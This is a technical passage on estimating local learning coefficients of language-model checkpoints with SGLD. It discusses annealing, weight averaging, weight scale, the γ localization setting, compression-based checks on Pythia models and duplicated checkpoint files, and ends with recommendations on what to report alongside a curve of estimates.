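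These predictions assume a nearly quadratic loss, so the draws would have to stay close to the checkpoint. The sampler's step must also be small enough for the sharpest branch, and every branch should use the same settings. Repeating the cooldown at several token counts, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did for quantization, would show whether the effect of annealing changes as the model develops.

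Averaging weights is a substitute for annealing that needs no extra training. In a quadratic valley, the average of k independent positions has 1/k of their average excess loss. Averaging ten well-separated checkpoints from a constant-rate run would therefore raise the contribution in the settling example from 0.478 to 0.498, as a tenfold lower rate does. Checkpoints saved close together help less because the weights have hardly moved between them in shallow directions. If the river bends, the average lies off its course and has a higher loss.

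Averaging does not reproduce the other effects of annealing. In the 160-million-parameter model of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, the averaged weights had a lower loss than the constant-rate checkpoints but a higher loss than the annealed models. The averaged weights also lay in flatter regions and outperformed every annealed model after 3-bit quantization. An estimate at the averaged weights therefore reasonably approximates settling without sharpening. The remaining gap between the averaged and annealed estimates would reflect curvature and learning, as long as the average is taken close enough to the end of the run to match the annealed model's position along the river.

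## Which comparisons across a training run hold

Like annealing, changes in slope, sampler settings or weight scale can shift an estimate while the model's function stays the same. A comparison between two checkpoints holds only if these influences are equal at both, or too small to account for the difference.

### Changes that leave the function alone

The loss can be steeper at one setting of the weights than at another that computes the same function. In the two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², every point with w₁w₂ = 0.7 gives the same output, and the gradient norm there is 0.6·‖w‖, which is 0.71 when the weights are equal and 4.2 at (7, 0.1).

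Sampler settings change the estimate even when the weights are identical. With τ = 21.7, γ = 100 and a step size of 0.001, a direction of curvature 50 contributes 0.65, while an exact sampler would give 0.46. Doubling the step size raises the contribution to 1.12. The number of steps also matters if the chain is too short to settle.

The estimate also depends on the scale of the weights, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a normalization layer makes the loss independent of the scale of a group of weights, so that L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides shows that multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c and the Hessian by c², so doubling the weights quarters every curvature. At τ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a direction whose curvature falls from 1 to 0.25 contributes 0.026 to the estimate instead of 0.089. The true LLC does not change, because doubling is a smooth,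 invertible change of coordinates.

The slope term also shrinks. If the same direction had a slope of 0.3, doubling the weights would halve the slope and raise the total contribution from −0.23 to −0.07. Growing weights can therefore lower a positive estimate and raise a negative one.

For a chain that has settled, scale matters only because of the localization. Without localization, the contribution is ½ − τ·g²/(2h), and g²/(2h) is the same at both scales. A researcher can therefore cancel the effect of doubling the weights by dividing γ by four and multiplying the sampler's step size by four. This correction is harder to apply in most language models, because normalization acts on a running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. The loss then stays the same only if everything that adds to the sum is scaled by the same factor. Each group of weights with its own free scale also needs its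 own γ.

How software stores a model matters for the same reason. Some tools fold the multipliers of a normalization layer into the next weight matrix. This doesn't change the function, and it doesn't change the LLC if every multiplier is non-zero. But a multiplier of 2 doubles the folded weights and reduces the curvature along them to a quarter of what it was, so the two versions of a checkpoint will generally give different LLC estimates.

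### Fixed or retuned settings

Tuning the sampler separately for each checkpoint gives every chain the best chance of behaving well, but it can also create artificial jumps in the curve. If γ rose from 100 to 200 halfway through a run, the contribution from a direction of curvature 1 would fall from 0.089 to 0.049, lowering the estimate even though the model had not changed.

Using the same SGLD settings at every checkpoint avoids jumps in the estimate caused by changing them, but chains can diverge early in training under settings that work later. In the quadratic model, SGLD is stable only while s(τh + γ) is below 4, where s is the step size and h is the curvature. A step size tuned on the final checkpoint therefore fails at any earlier checkpoint that has a direction with much higher curvature. A step size small enough for the checkpoint with the highest curvature may be too small for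 chains of the same length to settle at the others.

A reasonable compromise is to fix τ and γ, which define the sampler's target distribution, and to vary the step size and chain length only where necessary. If the steps are small and the chain reaches equilibrium, the estimate does not depend on step size or chain length. To check whether a change in these settings affected the estimates, one can run the old and new settings on several checkpoints around the change, and join the two parts of the curve only if the results agree.

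Using the same random seeds at every checkpoint, as Hoogland and colleagues did, makes differences between checkpoints more precise than the overall level of the curve. If each estimate has a sampling error with a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two independent estimates has an error of about 4.2. A correlation of 0.9 between the errors reduces this to about 1.3, but the whole curve may still be 3 too high or too low. Shared batches can also affect the curve's shape. If they happen to contain a lot of computer code, the curve may bend when the model learns code. Re-estimating the whole curve with a second set of seeds tests for both problems.

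### How the estimate depends on localization

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that learning coefficient estimates depend log-linearly on the setting γ. (Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fit its training data.) Estimates for one network differed by orders of magnitude as γ varied, and the relationship held at every sampler step size the researchers tried. They conclude that comparing estimates requires constant settings, and that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult.

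They attribute the relationship to the larger volume that a less localized sampler explores, but a wide spread of curvatures would also produce it. If the number of directions with curvature above μ is proportional to μ^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, then the soft count is proportional to γ^(−a), which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The growth that Ji and colleagues measured in Pythia-1B corresponds to an a of about 0.6 over much of their range.

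Constant settings are necessary but not sufficient, because the choice of γ can reverse the order of two checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint A has 100 directions of curvature 1 and checkpoint B has 20 directions of curvature 100, with no slope at either. Their LLCs are 50 and 10. At τ = 21.7, the quadratic formula gives these estimates:

| γ | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.2 | 10.0 |
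| 100 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

They are in the right order only at γ = 10. The grokking study ran its sweep on a single trained network, so it does not show whether the order of checkpoints within a run stays the same when γ changes.

### Compression as an external check

Urdshals and colleagues provide the main external check on estimates in large language models. They compared the estimates with how much compression Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters tolerate.

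Their theory extends the principle of minimum description length, under which models are compared by the length of the two-part message that Scherlis and Belrose also use. The sender and receiver share a finite list of distributions. If the precision of the list increases in proportion to the number of samples n, the volume law implies that the message exceeds the ideal length by λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n, plus bounded terms. The proof assumes independent samples and a model that can match the data source exactly.

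A less formal argument connects this to quantization. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing δ divides the parameter space into cells of volume δ^d. If a cell must be no larger than the region within a loss tolerance ε of a minimum, then by the volume law each weight needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits of precision.

This formula can't explain the size of the measurements. Urdshals and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.5, for which log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. That is never more than half a bit, and for an LLC of 300 in a model of 70 million parameters it is about 0.000004 bits. Most of the required precision must come from the constant c in the volume law, which depends on curvature and is missing from the formula.

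To measure compressibility, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced levels between −m and m, moving any weight outside this interval to its nearest end. They chose m to minimize the loss after rounding. The critical number of levels is the smallest number that raises the loss by at most 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since a 0.5 increase divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.65. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend near there, and other tolerances gave similar results.

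The estimates came from four chains of 100 or 200 steps with a preconditioned sampler, τ = 30 and γ = 300. Within each model, the critical number of levels rose linearly with the estimate over a large part of training. The linear fits had R² values of at least 0.98.

The fits omit some checkpoints, which the plots show as transparent markers, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them. The quantization method also failed at step 90,000 for the 14-million and 70-million models. Urdshals and colleagues excluded all checkpoints after step 90,000 because of apparent instability in the original training runs. On Pythia's cosine schedule, the learning rate at that step was still about 38 percent of its peak, so the study does not test late annealing.

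Two quantities that both rise throughout training can easily have a high R². For example, log t and the fifth root of t, where t is the training step, have an R² of 0.99 over steps 2,000 to 90,000 at checkpoints evenly spaced in log t. In most of these models the estimate rises smoothly with the training step, and plotting the critical number of levels against the step looks much the same as plotting it against the estimate. Correlating the changes between neighboring checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did for curvature, would be a stricter test.

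The form of the relationship is also uncertain. The formula predicts a straight line in the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fits use the number itself. Both versions look almost straight if the number only doubles over the fitted range.

Other kinds of compression gave broadly similar but less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues approximated weight matrices by products of smaller ones, models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less compression. The exception was the 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose tolerance leveled off late in training while its estimate kept rising. Removing random attention heads and retraining for 1,000 steps gave curves too irregular to compare with the estimates.

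### Whether the two measures share a weakness

One objection to this check is that quantization and the estimator may both respond to weight scale and curvature, so they could agree without either tracking the LLC.

The objection is weak for a uniform change of scale. If all the weights doubled without changing the function, the best interval would also double and the critical number of levels would stay the same. The estimate would fall, so the change would disturb the linear relation rather than create it. Uneven growth is more of a concern, because one interval covers all the weights, and growth in some makes the grid coarser for the others.

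Urdshals and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, which gives some evidence on this point. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. The relation was more complicated when the noise had the same absolute size for every weight, which they suggest is probably due to changes in weight magnitude. A tightly localized SGLD estimate would be closest to tolerance of this equal-sized noise, since both depend on the Hessian trace. But their sampler was preconditioned and gave different weights different amounts of noise, so these results do not settle the matter.

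Curvature is the more serious problem. On a fine grid with spacing δ, independent rounding errors have variance δ²/12 and raise a quadratic loss by about δ²·tr H/24. Setting this increase to 0.5 gives a critical number of levels of about

m · √(tr H / 3)

Sharper curvature therefore raises both the critical number of levels and the LLC estimate, so the two could increase together while the LLC itself stayed the same.

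Another possible explanation is the size of the estimates, which are in the hundreds. At τ = 30, an estimate of 200 means that the sampled networks had an average loss 6.7 higher than the checkpoint's. If the checkpoint's loss were 3, the sampled loss would be 9.7, close to the 10.8 of a uniform guess. With networks this poor, the estimate may largely reflect the training loss, rising as the loss falls, as Ji and colleagues found at other settings. Fitting the critical number of levels to the training loss alone would show how much the estimate adds, but Urdshals and colleagues report no such fit.

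The check is still useful because quantization involves no sampling chain and so can't share the sampler's errors. It supports using fixed settings to order the checkpoints of one Pythia model up to step 90,000, but it is not evidence that the estimates approximate the LLC. Urdshals and colleagues say they compare only checkpoints of the same model because they hypothesize that the poorly understood effect of τ does not confound those comparisons.

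### Errors in the checkpoint files

A comparison can also fail because a file does not contain the weights for the training step on its label. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed hashes (short codes derived from a file's contents) for 23 public Pythia checkpoints. The Pythia-2.8B files for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 contain identical weights, so the researchers excluded that model from their main analysis. The other checkpoints they measured were distinct.

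Checkpoints with identical weights give identical estimates when they share seeds, which would look like a perfect plateau. If the seeds were independent, differences between the estimates would at least show the size of the sampling error. Urdshals and colleagues studied a range that includes two of these steps, and their models include Pythia-2.8B. If they used the same files, their curve for that model contains repeated points.

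Hashes detect duplicate checkpoints but not weights from a different run, which appear to be the problem with the Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000. One can look for such errors by measuring every checkpoint's loss and its distance from neighboring checkpoints, and checking for sudden jumps.

### Ranking the comparisons

The timing of plateaus and sharp bends is the most trustworthy comparison, provided the settings stay fixed. A slow change in weight scale or learning rate adds a gradual drift to the curve, which can shift its peaks. Near a peak at step t₀, the curve is roughly −½a(t − t₀)² plus a constant, where a measures how sharply it bends. A drift with slope b moves the peak by b/a steps, which is small for a sharp peak but can be large for a broad one. Drift can also create or remove a plateau that is only a flatter stretch in a long rise or fall.

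An informal forum report on the toy model of superposition suggests that a large overall drift in the estimate need not mean that new structure has formed, though this is weak evidence from a tiny model. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings had a clean plateau followed by a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix. In those runs, the estimate was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But with less sparse inputs, for which no such transition occurs, the estimate drifted about three times as much as in the standard setup. A bend in the estimate is stronger evidence of new structure if a separate measurement of the model changes at the same time.

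The order of checkpoints within a phase of constant learning rate is the next most reliable comparison. A constant learning rate removes the main cause of changes in the amount of bouncing and the curvature limit. The order can still be wrong if the weights grow, the slope changes or the two checkpoints have very different spreads of curvature. It is more reliable if it is the same at several values of γ and the difference between the estimates is well above the sampling error. Pythia has no such phase, but the steps between the end of warmup and step 40,000 come closest to one.

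Comparisons between estimates from before and after annealing are less reliable, because settling and sharper curvature both tend to raise the estimate. Unless the runs being compared branch from the same checkpoint, the direction of the change is informative mainly when the estimate falls.

The same caution applies to separate runs with different learning rates. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, networks trained with higher rates had lower peak estimates and generalized sooner. The paper suggests that higher rates steer training away from regions with a high LLC. The training loss is close to zero in that phase, so settling probably explains little of the difference. But a higher rate also lowers the limit on curvature, which could lower the estimate even if the LLC is the same.

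Comparisons between different models are the least reliable, since the sampler's settings usually differ too. Urdshals and colleagues used step sizes from 0.001 for their smallest model to 0.000003 for their largest. They ran the largest model's chains for only 100 steps, half as many as the smallest model's. Without preconditioning, the sampler would need about 7 steps to settle along a flat direction in the smallest model and about 2,200 in the largest. Preconditioning changes these times by an amount that depends on each model's gradients, so it does not put the estimates on a common scale.

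Comparisons within a family of small models can be more reliable. For networks with K hidden units trained to add numbers modulo p, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives an LLC of ½K(3p − 1) under certain conditions. With the sampler's settings fixed, the estimates at the end of training rose linearly with both K and p. The paper interprets the absolute values only up to an unknown scale. The result supports comparing proportions within the family, but it does not show that the estimates equal the LLC, because a soft count would also be proportional to K if every hidden unit added the same set of curvatures.

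### What to report with a curve of estimates

Five measurements would let a reader judge most of these comparisons.

| Measurement | How to make it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Use gradients from two large, independent batches at each checkpoint | A changing slope |
| Loss traces | Record the loss along every chain, beginning at the checkpoint | Escapes, unsettled chains and ruined predictions |
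| γ sweep | Try at least three values on early, middle and late checkpoints | An order that depends on localization |
| Behavioral-loss estimate | Keep τ, γ and the seeds the same | Changes caused by the slope |
| Fisher baseline | Calculate the soft count at the same γ/τ | Changes that curvature alone explains |

The report should also give the learning rate and weight norms at each checkpoint, the file hashes, and whether the software folded any normalization weights.

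The squared norm of a single batch gradient overestimates ‖g‖² on average because it includes the batch noise. The dot product of gradients from two independent batches is correct on average. If no curvature is negative, the slope term in the quadratic model is at most τ²‖g‖²/γ, which a researcher can calculate before running any chains. With the settings of Urdshals and colleagues, this bound is 3‖g‖², so a gradient norm of 1 would lower an estimate in the hundreds by no more than 3.

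For the traces, it helps to give λ̂/τ, the average excess loss of the sampled networks, next to each estimate so that readers can see whether those networks can still predict text. If the excess is several nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), the training loss belongs among the baselines too.

The behavioral-loss estimate requires new chains. If the ordinary estimate rises between two checkpoints and the behavioral one does not, the likely reason is a shrinking slope. Early in training the two losses can also differ in curvature, so this interpretation is safer for later checkpoints.

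The Fisher baseline should be a soft count where possible, because the trace alone can be misleading. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports averages over 100 random seeds in which the estimate and the Hessian trace rise and fall together until the network generalizes. The estimate then keeps falling to a plateau while the trace rises. The paper interprets this as the network becoming simpler while the directions it still uses become sharper. A soft count could also fall under those conditions, as in the regression transformer.
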